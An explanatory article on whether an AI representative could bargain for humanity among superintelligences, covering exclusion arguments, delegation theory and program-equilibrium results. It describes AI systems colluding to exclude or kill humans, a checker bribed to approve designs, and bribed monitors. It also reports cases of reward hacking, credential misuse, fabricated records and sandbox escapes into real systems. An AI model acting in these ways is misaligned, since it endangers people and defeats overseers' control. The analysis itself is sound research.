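# Aligned AI representatives of humanity in bargaining among superintelligences

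## Why humans might be left out, and the idea of sending an AI in their place

An aligned AI representative of humanity is a hypothetical AI system that would bargain and make binding commitments on behalf of humans in a world where several superintelligent systems strike deals with one another. The idea responds to a worry among some writers on AI risk that such systems could reach agreements by reading and predicting each other, and that humans would be left out because they can do neither. Neither the representative nor the superintelligences it would face exist, so arguments for and against the idea have to draw on theorems about simple programs, experiments with present-day AI systems, and older arrangements in which one party spoke for another.

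A superintelligence is an AI system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and negotiation. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger from advanced AI, defines it slightly differently, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A principal is a party on whose behalf someone else acts, such as a lawyer's client. Here the principals are humanity or some group of humans, the representative is the AI system that acts for them, and a counterpart is another superintelligence that the representative bargains with, usually one that does not share human aims. An aligned system tries to do what its principals want. A corrigible system accepts correction, redirection or shutdown by its principals. An aligned system might not be corrigible, because it could want just what its principals want and still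 resist shutdown on the ground that it serves them better while running.

### The claim that humans cannot take part

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, gave the best-known version of this worry in 2022. He asked readers to imagine twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thinks the natural equilibrium, an arrangement that no party gains by leaving on its own, is for the twenty to cooperate with each other and not with humanity. His reason is that the coordination schemes he has in mind require reasoning reliably about the code of a superintelligence, which humans cannot do.

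He applied this to safety schemes in which one AI checks another. Suppose an AI with the hidden goal of making paperclips checks designs from an AI with the hidden goal of making staples (stock examples of goals unconnected with human welfare). The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. A checker that can verify this commitment has a strong reason to approve them. The human supervisors cannot verify it, so nobody would offer them the deal.

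On this view, the systems' different goals don't matter much, because unless those goals are exact opposites, there is usually some outcome that both prefer to a fight. For example, one participant in the later discussion suggested that two systems might both rather kill all humans and toss a coin for the universe than leave humans time to switch them both off.

### How prediction changes the Prisoner's Dilemma

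The standard model of the difficulty is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same holds for B. If both reason this way, they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by both cooperating.

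*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article, models humans and misaligned AI systems of human-level generality as caught in this trap by default. In its model, each side's dominant strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would badly harm both. The article proposes that the right set of legal rights for AIs would change the two sides' incentives so that conflict is no longer worthwhile.

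Mutual prediction keeps the payoffs the same but drops the assumption that A's choice makes no difference to B's. Suppose B cooperates if it predicts that A will cooperate and defects otherwise, and its prediction is correct with probability *p*. If A cooperates, A gets 2 when B is right and 0 when B is wrong, for an average of 2*p*. If A defects, A gets 1 when B is right and 3 when B is wrong, for an average of *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*. Cooperating is better for A when 2*p* is greater than 3 − 2*p*, which means *p* must be above three quarters.

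Now let A be a superintelligence and B a human. If the human reads A no better than a coin toss would, A averages 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so it defects. This holds even if A reads the human perfectly, because a human who cannot read A cannot make good treatment depend on A's good behaviour. If B is instead a second superintelligence that reads A correctly nearly every time, A averages close to 2 by cooperating and a little over 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

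The three-quarters figure applies only to these payoffs. If the reward for betraying a cooperator rises from 3 to 30, the accuracy B needs rises to about 97 percent. A fairly accurate reader would therefore be inadequate if betrayal could win control of the whole future.

The arithmetic doesn't show that cooperation also requires B to be bound to its rule, and A to be able to see that it is. Otherwise, B could read A as a cooperator and then earn 3 by defecting at the last moment. Work on program equilibrium (a pair of programs that read each other's code, where neither owner gains by submitting a different program) formalizes this for simple cases.

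### A promise with a condition humans cannot meet

Some readers of Yudkowsky's list suspected that the exclusion of humans depended on a sudden jump in AI abilities. One suggested that if AI systems developed slowly within human law and custom, they might form habits of cooperation that still included humans.

The reply accepted that the start would be slow. In its scenario, many AI systems have goals that give each of them some reason to remove any rival it safely can. While they are weak, they behave well, trade with humans and obey human law, because none of them would win a fight. Then one of them finds a technology that can reliably kill every human. If the technology can also destroy the rival AI systems, the finder uses it and takes over. If it works only on humans, the finder kills them and goes on competing or making deals with its rivals.

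The most instructive variant adds a promise. The technology can kill humans and AI systems alike, but the finder has already bound itself never to use such a thing against any agent that meets two conditions:

- (a) the agent is smart enough to inspect the finder's source code and confirm with confidence that the promise is there;
- (b) the agent has verifiably made the same promise.

Other AI systems may meet both conditions. Humans meet neither, so the promise leaves them exposed.

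Condition (a) alone excludes humans, because it requires an ability that no human has. The exclusion need not come from malice. A purely self-interested system has reason to make a promise only when doing so changes what others do, and a party that cannot confirm the promise has no reason to respond to it. The coin-tossing reader in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example is in the same position. Even without (a), condition (b) would exclude humans, because a human brain has no source code to inspect and a government's promise may not outlast the next election.

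An AI representative could in principle meet both conditions. It would meet (a) if it were capable enough to read the finder's code, and (b) if it ran on code that the finder could read and that actually bound it. The idea is attractive because meeting the conditions takes certain abilities, and an AI acting for humans might have abilities that humans lack.

But the promise covers *agents that meet the conditions*, so a representative that met them would so far have secured only its own safety. To protect the humans it represents, it would have to strike a further bargain, offering its own restraint only to systems that also spare those humans. The finder has reason to accept if that restraint is worth more to it than whatever it gains by killing them. The humans, however, have promised nothing themselves. A finder that disarms toward the representative would want some assurance that they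 won't order the representative to break its word, or build a second system that never made the promise.

The scenario is only an illustration, and it assumes that a system's code can establish what the system will do and that its promises are binding. But its argument against relying on slow development is stronger than those assumptions might suggest. Accumulated knowledge can produce a decisive weapon without any leap in intelligence, as it did when humans developed nuclear weapons. And AI systems that find law useful can negotiate a new legal order among themselves once they no longer need the old one.

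### Doubts about easy cooperation

The argument so far assumes that superintelligences would find cooperation easy. Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, doubts this. He agrees that it is usually wise to assume a superintelligence can do what looks impossible to us, but he thinks this rule fails for tasks that get harder as the players get smarter. For example, getting better at Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself, because the copy improves too. Reaching agreements that waste nothing seems to him to be a similar task, since smarter parties can devise better ways to guarantee a deal but also better ways to cheat on it for a slightly larger share. The guarantees might improve faster than the cheating, but he points out that this is an extra assumption that needs its own argument.

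One critic argued that AI systems with unrelated goals have no more reason to side with each other than with humans, provided humans still hold some relevant power. The critic added that if a few of the twenty systems leaned even slightly toward human interests, a coalition friendlier to humans might form around them. Yudkowsky answers that the systems side with each other because each can model the range of ways the other might be thinking, while humans cannot model the systems in this way.

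Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, takes a position between Yudkowsky's and that of people who hope many AI systems will check each other as the branches of the American government do. He expects AI systems to have better tools for cooperation than humans, and so to cooperate more with each other than with us. He notes that cats have done remarkably well at getting people to feed and nurse them, but people also organise to have cats spayed, and cats can't take part in those discussions. The Amish do better. They pay lower medical fees because they can credibly promise not to sue, since any member who starts a lawsuit can expect expulsion. McCluskey offers the Amish as a mixed case and still thinks their position fairly tenuous, but their lower fees are encouraging for anyone who wants to send a representative, because a small and otherwise weak group got better terms by making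 a believable promise.

He also doubts that AI systems will soon understand each other as clearly as Yudkowsky's scenario requires. Their values will probably not be written as one explicit formula, and one system may be unsure whether another is lying about the code it runs. So he expects a delay of unknown length before AI systems come close to merging, which means replacing themselves with one system that pursues an agreed compromise between their goals. During that delay, humans might have enough bargaining power to get some of their values into the compromise. He finds this hard to analyse and says it makes him nervous.

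These doubts help humans less than one might hope. If superintelligences struggle to trust one another, the twenty may never unite to exclude humans, but they would struggle to trust a representative for the same reasons. A representative could most easily join the deal in the world Yudkowsky describes, where any sufficiently able system can check any other. Anyone who answers him by proposing a representative therefore has to accept much of his premise.

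### Delegation as a reply

Yudkowsky remarked in passing that anyone who could understand a superintelligence well enough to join its deals would not need an elaborate arrangement of many AI systems. They could negotiate with a single one or, better, build one that they knew would cooperate with them. He meant this as a reason for pessimism, since he thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI. The most obvious objection to sending an AI representative is that doing so may presuppose a solution to alignment.

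*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, also discusses AI delegates, but in response to a different danger. It describes economies, cultures and states that slowly stop needing human labour and judgement, and as a result stop serving human interests. This scenario involves no war among superintelligences and doesn't require any AI system to plot. Among several ways to strengthen human influence, the paper suggests developing AI delegates that can "advocate for people's interest with high fidelity" and are better able to keep up with the competition that is pushing humans out.

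That is one item in a list, and the paper doesn't describe how to design a delegate or how one would bargain, make promises or prove its loyalty to a suspicious counterpart. It supports the general idea that people who cannot keep up might send an AI that can, but it is not evidence that this would work among superintelligences.

Elsewhere the paper warns, though not about delegates specifically, that using one well-behaved institution to restrain another can shift the burden onto the first. If AI takes over most work and the state supports everyone out of the proceeds, citizens lose the influence they had as taxpayers, and the government gains power over them. A representative on which all humans depended for their safety might gain similar power over them. The paper also warns that society can keep drifting away from human interests while each AI system correctly follows its own local instructions.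 This drift could therefore continue even if a delegate did everything it was told.

A representative can therefore answer the exclusion claim only if it meets six conditions. These are not independent, and some conflict with each other. For example, a promise that binds the representative also limits what its principals can later tell it to do.

1. *It is aligned enough.* It tries to get what its principals want, closely enough that they are better off with it at the table than without it. How close that must be depends on the task.
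2. *Counterparts can verify it.* They can find out what it will do, and don't have to take its word or its makers' word.
3. *It can commit.* When it accepts a restriction on its later choices, the restriction holds even when breaking it would pay.
4. *It stays acceptable to its principals.* They go on recognising it as theirs and keep whatever power to correct or replace it they insist on having.
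5. *It has something to offer.* Counterparts gain more from a deal that includes humans than from one that leaves them out.
6. *It is capable enough in time.* It can read its counterparts and hold its own against them before they have settled matters among themselves.

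## Does the idea assume that alignment is already solved?

Yudkowsky's remark that it would be simpler to build one AI that cooperates with us suggests that the whole proposal is circular. Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. A representative that humans could trust in these negotiations would have to be an aligned superintelligence.
2. People who can build an aligned superintelligence don't need a way around misaligned ones.
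3. So the only people who could send a representative are people who don't need one.

The conclusion follows from (1) and (2), so a defender of the proposal has to reject one of them. Dropping "superintelligence" from (1) is unlikely to work, because a representative much weaker than its counterparts couldn't understand them or check their promises. "Aligned" is easier to question, since people are often right to hire lawyers and brokers whose interests differ from their own. Premise (2) doesn't allow for the possibility that one developer solves alignment while another does not.

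### How much alignment a delegate needs

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when a person should hand decisions to an AI system that doesn't fully share her values. In the model, a principal, Alice, decides whether to let an agent, Bob, choose for her. She assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and to what Bob might believe and want. Each of them picks the option with the highest expected value according to their own beliefs and values. Alice has to weigh how accurate Bob's beliefs are, how close his values are to hers, and his *reach*, meaning the options and situations open to him but not to her.

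The strictest standard is that Alice would hand Bob any decision whatever. In the model's vocabulary, she *values* Bob if, for every set of options *A* and every option *a* in it,

E[*u*(*B*(*A*))] ≥ E[*u*(*a*)],

where *u* is Alice's utility, *B*(*A*) is the option Bob picks from *A*, and E is the average by Alice's own probabilities. In words, she always expects to do at least as well by letting Bob choose as by choosing for herself.

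According to their theorem, this holds exactly when Alice would adopt Bob's preferences if she learned precisely what he believes and wants. If she would then prefer *a* to *b*, Bob must prefer *a* to *b* too. Alice needn't agree with Bob beforehand, just as a patient may have no idea which drug is best and still expect to agree with her doctor once she knows what the doctor thinks. But the condition rules out any difference in values that would remain after Alice learned about it, which is why Herrmann and colleagues call it near-perfect alignment.

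The proof shows why the standard is so strict. Suppose one possible version of Bob would pick *b* where Alice, knowing she faced that version, would pick *a*. We can then construct two options that give *a* and *b* respectively if Bob is that version, and the same outcome as each other if he is any other version. That version of Bob takes the option that gives *b*. By delegating, Alice loses something in that case and gains nothing in the others, so she should have chosen for herself. One disagreement is therefore enough to defeat universal delegation, provided that a choice isolating it is available. The proof assumes that one is, through a condition Herrmann and colleagues call *richness*: if two acts are available, so is the act of doing one if some event happens and the other if it doesn't.

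Alice can tolerate much more misalignment in Bob if he only has to do better than her on average, over the problems that are likely to come up. For simple gambles that one can accept or refuse, Herrmann and colleagues score each decision-maker by adding up the losses (bad gambles accepted and good ones refused) and subtracting the gains (good gambles accepted), so a lower score is better. Alice should delegate if Bob's score on the problems he would face is no higher than hers on the problems she would face.

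One example uses five boxes. Each box holds one of the listed payoffs, all equally likely, and whoever reaches a box may open it or leave it shut.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average | Decision | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave shut | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Bob only |
| 5 | always 5 | 5 | Open | Bob only |

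Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values here, and differ only in reach. Alice meets each of her three boxes equally often and averages (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.67. Bob averages (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5, or 1.9. Bob's score is lower (−1.57, against −0.11 for Alice), so Alice should delegate. (The scores differ from the average payoffs with their signs flipped because they also penalize good payoffs missed in box 3.) If Bob also has an interest of his own, a fee of 1 for every box he deals with, Alice is left with 0.9. That still beats 0.67, so she should send Bob even though he would like to take some of her money.

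One more box can reverse this. Suppose Bob can also reach a sixth box, which he likes to open for reasons of his own and which loses Alice 10 on average. His total over six boxes is then 9.5 − 10 = −0.5, so Alice's average is slightly below zero even before she pays the fee, and she should keep the decision. The same is true if the sixth box loses her anything more than 5.5. Herrmann and colleagues make the general point that greater reach can bring much worse options as well as better ones.

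Better information doesn't always make up for misalignment either. In another of their examples, Bob gets a useful hint about what is in a box, but his own stake in the outcome distorts how he uses it, so Alice does slightly better by opening the box herself.

### Is bargaining over humanity's future a narrow problem?

The representative has one task and a limited number of counterparts, and its instructions could be as simple as accepting any treaty under which humans survive and keep the Earth. At first sight, then, the lenient result applies, and a moderately misaligned representative might be good enough.

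But a settlement among superintelligences would shape most of what happened afterwards, and nobody could list its clauses in advance. Any contract with an "if" in it can supply the richness that the proof needs. The counterpart in a negotiation also helps to write the terms, whereas nobody designed the boxes to exploit Bob. A counterpart that could read the representative's code might look for the one point on which the representative and its humans disagree, and draft a clause around it. Bargaining is therefore much closer to the universal case than its single subject would suggest.

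How much this matters depends on what the representative wants for itself. Bob's fee is small, and Alice knows about it. A representative that wanted a fixed payment per treaty would leave humans with nearly everything it won. One that cared even slightly about making as many staples as possible would be more worrying, because a counterpart with half a universe to offer could promise it a great many.

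The best argument on the other side starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal. Herrmann and colleagues note that Alice should delegate even to an agent who is trying to minimise her payoff, if his worst option is better for her than her own best option. If humans without a representative face the weapon-finder from the earlier scenario, who kills everyone outside the promise, even their best option is terrible. Sending a disloyal representative would then be worthwhile even if it secured only a tenth of what a loyal one would.

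This seems to refute (1) as stated, because perfect alignment isn't always necessary, but only under some strong assumptions. Humans would have to be confident that exclusion means disaster, but McCluskey expects a delay before AI systems merge, which might leave humans with bargaining power of their own. They would also have to rule out a treaty with consequences worse than extinction. And they would have to compare sending a representative with not building another superintelligence at all. If the representative is misaligned badly enough, sending it may only increase the number of systems dividing up the universe from twenty to twenty-one.

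### A world in which only some developers succeed

A stronger reply is to accept that the representative must be aligned but reject (2). Suppose that one developer has solved alignment and three others have released misaligned systems. If the aligned system can't safely destroy the other three, it has to compete or bargain with them. Humans in this situation know how to build an aligned superintelligence and still need one to negotiate for them. The circularity objection misses this case because it assumes that if somebody can build an aligned superintelligence, there are no misaligned ones to deal with.

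A commentator on a related question, whether aligned systems could keep their share of resources against unaligned ones, was unsure how a world with both would come about. The commentator usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway, so that unaligned systems end up with most of the resources. But the commentator could see one way to get a mixed world, in which there are many AI systems, their abilities grow gradually, and people have mostly solved alignment, but somebody still creates unaligned systems by accident or out of malice.

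Each of those conditions matters. If abilities jump suddenly, the first superintelligence probably wins outright and leaves nobody to bargain with, whether or not it is aligned. If people haven't mostly solved alignment, an aligned representative might exist but would speak for a side with very little to bargain with. There also has to be a reason the solution doesn't spread. It might be expensive, its discoverer might keep it secret, or a careless developer might skip it to save time. If the method were cheap and public, mainly the malicious cases would remain, since a careless developer would have little reason not to use it.

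The mixed world is therefore an exception to the objection, but a fairly specific one. Even in some mixed worlds, a representative would add little. If aligned systems held 99 percent of the resources, for example, the unaligned ones would be the ones seeking a deal. A representative would be most useful to humans where neither side could ignore the other.

AI systems already differ a good deal from one developer to another. The AI safety company Gray Swan tests for reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for two Anthropic models, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These gaps are weak evidence for a mixed world, because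 they make it less plausible that all developers will succeed or fail together. They don't sort developers into those who have solved alignment and those who haven't, since reward hacking is one symptom among many and two newer Google models did best in the same tracker at resisting hidden malicious instructions.

### Would a partly aligned representative with checks do?

Someone who doubts that anyone will solve alignment might settle for a roughly aligned representative and add safeguards. It could have a narrow mandate, other AI systems could monitor it, and humans could approve the result.

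The delegation results give some support to the narrow mandate, since a principal can tolerate more misalignment in an agent that faces fewer kinds of problem. If a representative can only accept or reject a treaty that humans have already drafted, its counterpart can't slip in a clause. But the representative also can't respond to an offer that nobody foresaw, and humans drafting a treaty for superintelligences may well leave loopholes in it.

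Yudkowsky's example of a paperclip-maker that checks a staple-maker's designs illustrates a problem with using other AI systems to monitor the representative. A counterpart that can bribe the representative can try to bribe the monitor too. Monitoring might still work if the monitor is simpler than the representative and has fewer wants to exploit, but a simpler monitor might also miss more. Human approval is similarly limited because it only stops terms whose consequences humans can understand.

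Herrmann and colleagues also simulated repeated delegation, in which Alice learns whether Bob is worth using by trying him out. They add that this learning helps less as the stakes rise. Humans could watch a representative settle a thousand small disputes, but it might still behave differently in the one negotiation where it would gain by betraying them.

Any checks on the representative would have to restrain a system capable enough to bargain effectively with superintelligences. A system that present safeguards could reliably contain would probably be too weak for the job. Checks might still be worth having, for example if they limited the representative's channels to the outside world while leaving it free to read and reason. But they would reduce the need for alignment by an unknown amount, and someone would still have to find out how aligned the representative is.

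### How far developers can vouch for alignment in late 2026

Developers find it hard to establish that even today's systems are aligned. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI concedes that it can't test a model in every environment it might encounter, so it relies on proxies. It runs fixed tests for known failures, monitors models at work, and gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. One of the fixed tests for GPT-6.2 is directly relevant to a representative, because it measures whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

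Such tests lose some of their value when a model notices that it is being tested, though this doesn't always make the model look better than it is. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is meant to check) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Tests may therefore be good enough to show which of two candidate representatives is better, but not whether either is good enough to send.

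Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has become less confident about alignment over the year. In April it described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released, but acknowledged that the model sometimes took concerning actions. By September the company put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it more uncertain.

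Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. Staff found the fourth in transcripts missing from that search, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A much larger search then found nothing else as serious, although Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of that search had flagged.

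The newest Claude models look better on the measure closest to those incidents. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and gave them over 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. It also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. We can't tell from these numbers alone how much of the improvement would carry over to real-world use.

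All of this evidence comes from the developers. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design did test the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR conclusions from Anthropic's system card (the safety document released with a model), but these concern how capable the model is at research, not whether it is aligned.

The closest thing to outside confirmation of alignment is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes METR as questioning the method but affirming that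 the risk is low. The review is some evidence for that conclusion, but the reviewers were checking an argument and had no chance to examine the model.

Their verdict also concerns *risk*, and a model can pose little risk without being aligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that its safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists anyway. Part of the reassurance therefore comes from the models' limits. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic already considers some of these claims weaker for Mythos 5.2, because the model is better at acting covertly, though Anthropic thinks its conclusions still hold. A representative able to outmanoeuvre other superintelligences could presumably hide things from its human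 overseers too, so nobody could cite weak covert capabilities as a reason to trust it.

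## Programs that read each other's source code

Game theorists have studied a very simple version of the inspectable representative since the 1980s. In a program game, each player writes a computer program that reads the other program's source code (the text that tells a computer what to do) and then chooses a move. The players are the principals, and the programs are their representatives. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs where neither player can gain by replacing their own.

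In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0), players who choose a move directly both defect. If they submit programs instead, it is still an equilibrium for both to submit one that always defects. But a program can base its move on the program it faces, which makes cooperative equilibria possible too.

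The model mainly concerns verification and commitment. It assumes alignment, because each player writes their own program and it does exactly what they wrote. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, considers it quite a literal model of how different parties might deploy AI. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagines a charity that uses an AI system to divide up its donations and publishes the system's source code so that others can see what it will do.

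### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. The players also can't defect at the last moment, because the program's text determines what it will do.

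This only works if the texts match exactly. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that changing one comment (a note to human readers that the computer ignores) makes two such programs defect. An extra space would do the same, as would rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot and compare a population of them to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to write the list in advance, and the programs on it would have to accept this program too.

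CliqueBot would be nearly useless as a representative of humanity. In the toy game, a program's text contains no goals, so two rivals can submit the same program. But a real AI system presumably contains its goals, so a representative identical to a rival's AI would have the rival's goals instead of humanity's. The two sides could instead agree on a small shared program to make the decision for both, but then they would have to negotiate its contents.

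### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its move. But if programs A and B both do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, so neither finishes.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

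Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this outcome is harder to predict because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and about 95 percent guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

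The explanation is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because the assumption sounds harmless. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. A system that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true" could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A reliable proof system can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement would be correct only when it can prove the statement itself.

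The starting assumption holds for FairBots because they act on the proofs they find. Let A and B be two FairBots that different people wrote in different ways.

1. A cooperates if there is a proof that B will cooperate, and B cooperates if there is a proof that A will. Anyone can see this from their source code.
2. Suppose there were a proof that both cooperate. It would include a proof that B cooperates, so A would cooperate. It would also include a proof that A cooperates, so B would cooperate.
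3. The proof system can therefore prove "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate", since step 2 relies only on the source code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that both cooperate.
5. Each program finds this proof and cooperates.

A does not have to prove that B proves that A proves something, and so on without end, because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues describe it roughly as follows. The sentence S reads "if S is verified, the programs will cooperate". If the programs can verify S, they can also verify that they have done so, and from the two together they can conclude that they will cooperate. Reaching that conclusion makes them cooperate. So if S is verified, the programs cooperate, which is exactly what S states, and S is therefore true. This reasoning is itself a proof of S, and the programs can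 find it, so they cooperate.

Real programs can't search forever, but Critch's 2016 version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate if the limits are high enough. Speed is a more practical worry, because a program that tries every possible text in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the result doesn't depend on the order of the search, and that two programs that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. In 2022 they conjectured that an ordinary computer could run such programs with a more efficient search, but left this as an open problem.

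They also think human institutions might be able to do something similar. Two organisations would each adopt a policy of cooperating once they knew the other would. They would inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Nobody enforces the statement, and it comes true because both organisations act on it. Humans might therefore reach such agreements with each other without an AI representative. To reach one with a superintelligence, though, human inspectors would have to understand it well enough to predict what it would do.

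### Why a trusting representative does badly

FairBot defects by default. A friendlier program, which Critch and colleagues call CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. It therefore never takes advantage of a program that cooperates.

Yet two CUPODs defect against each other, by the FairBot argument with "defect" in place of "cooperate". A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it if the limit on proof length is high enough.

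CUPOD does even worse against FairBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured the outcome, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since proved it for a fully specified proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. FairBot's owner gets 3 and CUPOD's owner gets 0, though neither owner set out to exploit anyone. A representative that gave its counterparts the benefit of the doubt could lose in the same way to one that was merely careful.

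Unconditional cooperation is also risky. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a flaw, because FairBot could have defected and earned 3. They fix it with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but it exploits any program that always cooperates. If humans built a representative that would never harm anyone, a PrudentBot would exploit it. A representative therefore has to be able to refuse to cooperate, and its counterparts have to be able to see that it would.

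A representative's good intentions also don't help if its counterparts can't verify them. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove, within its limit on proof length, that the other program will cooperate. If a representative's code is too tangled to analyse, FairBot defects against it even if the representative was going to cooperate.

### Cooperating by simulation

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that proving anything about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that doesn't need proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see what move that program makes against it, and copies that move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player starts by cooperating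 and then copies the other player's last move. Later papers call the program ε-grounded FairBot, or grounded FairBot for short.

When two grounded FairBots meet, A may run B, which may run A, and so on. At each level, the program has a small chance ε of cooperating without running the other, so the chain almost certainly ends. The program one level up copies that cooperation, and so does each program above it, until both original programs cooperate. If ε is 0.1, each chain contains nine simulations on average.

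Now suppose someone hands in a constant defector against a grounded FairBot. With probability ε, the grounded FairBot cooperates and the defector gets 3. Otherwise it copies the defection and the defector gets 1. The defector's average is

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

Cooperating would have earned 2, so defecting is worse as long as 1 + 2ε is less than 2, or ε is below one half. With ε at 0.1, the defector averages 1.2.

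An opponent might instead defect only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability *q*, its average payoff is 1 + 2ε + *q*(1 − 2ε). When ε is below one half, that payoff rises with *q*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating.

The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. For example, it is two thirds if mutual cooperation pays 3 and betraying a cooperator pays 4. If betrayal pays enough, no value of ε works. If betrayal pays 30, as in the earlier example, and ε is 0.1, an opponent that defects at random one time in ten averages about 4.4, more than double what it would get by always cooperating. This happens because the simulation usually shows the opponent cooperating, and its choice in the real run is random and independent of the simulation. A proof-based FairBot would defect against such an opponent, since there is no proof that it will cooperate. Simulation is easier than proof,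 but it gives less protection when betrayal pays most.

### Do different designs cooperate with each other?

The people who build humanity's representative would have no say in how its counterparts work, so it matters a great deal whether programs of different designs can cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines this for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It includes CIMCIC, Critch and colleagues' variant of FairBot, which looks for a weaker kind of proof.

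| Program | When it cooperates | Which other designs it cooperates with |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | The other program's text is identical to its own | None |
| FairBot | It can prove that the other will cooperate | CIMCIC, PrudentBot, grounded FairBot |
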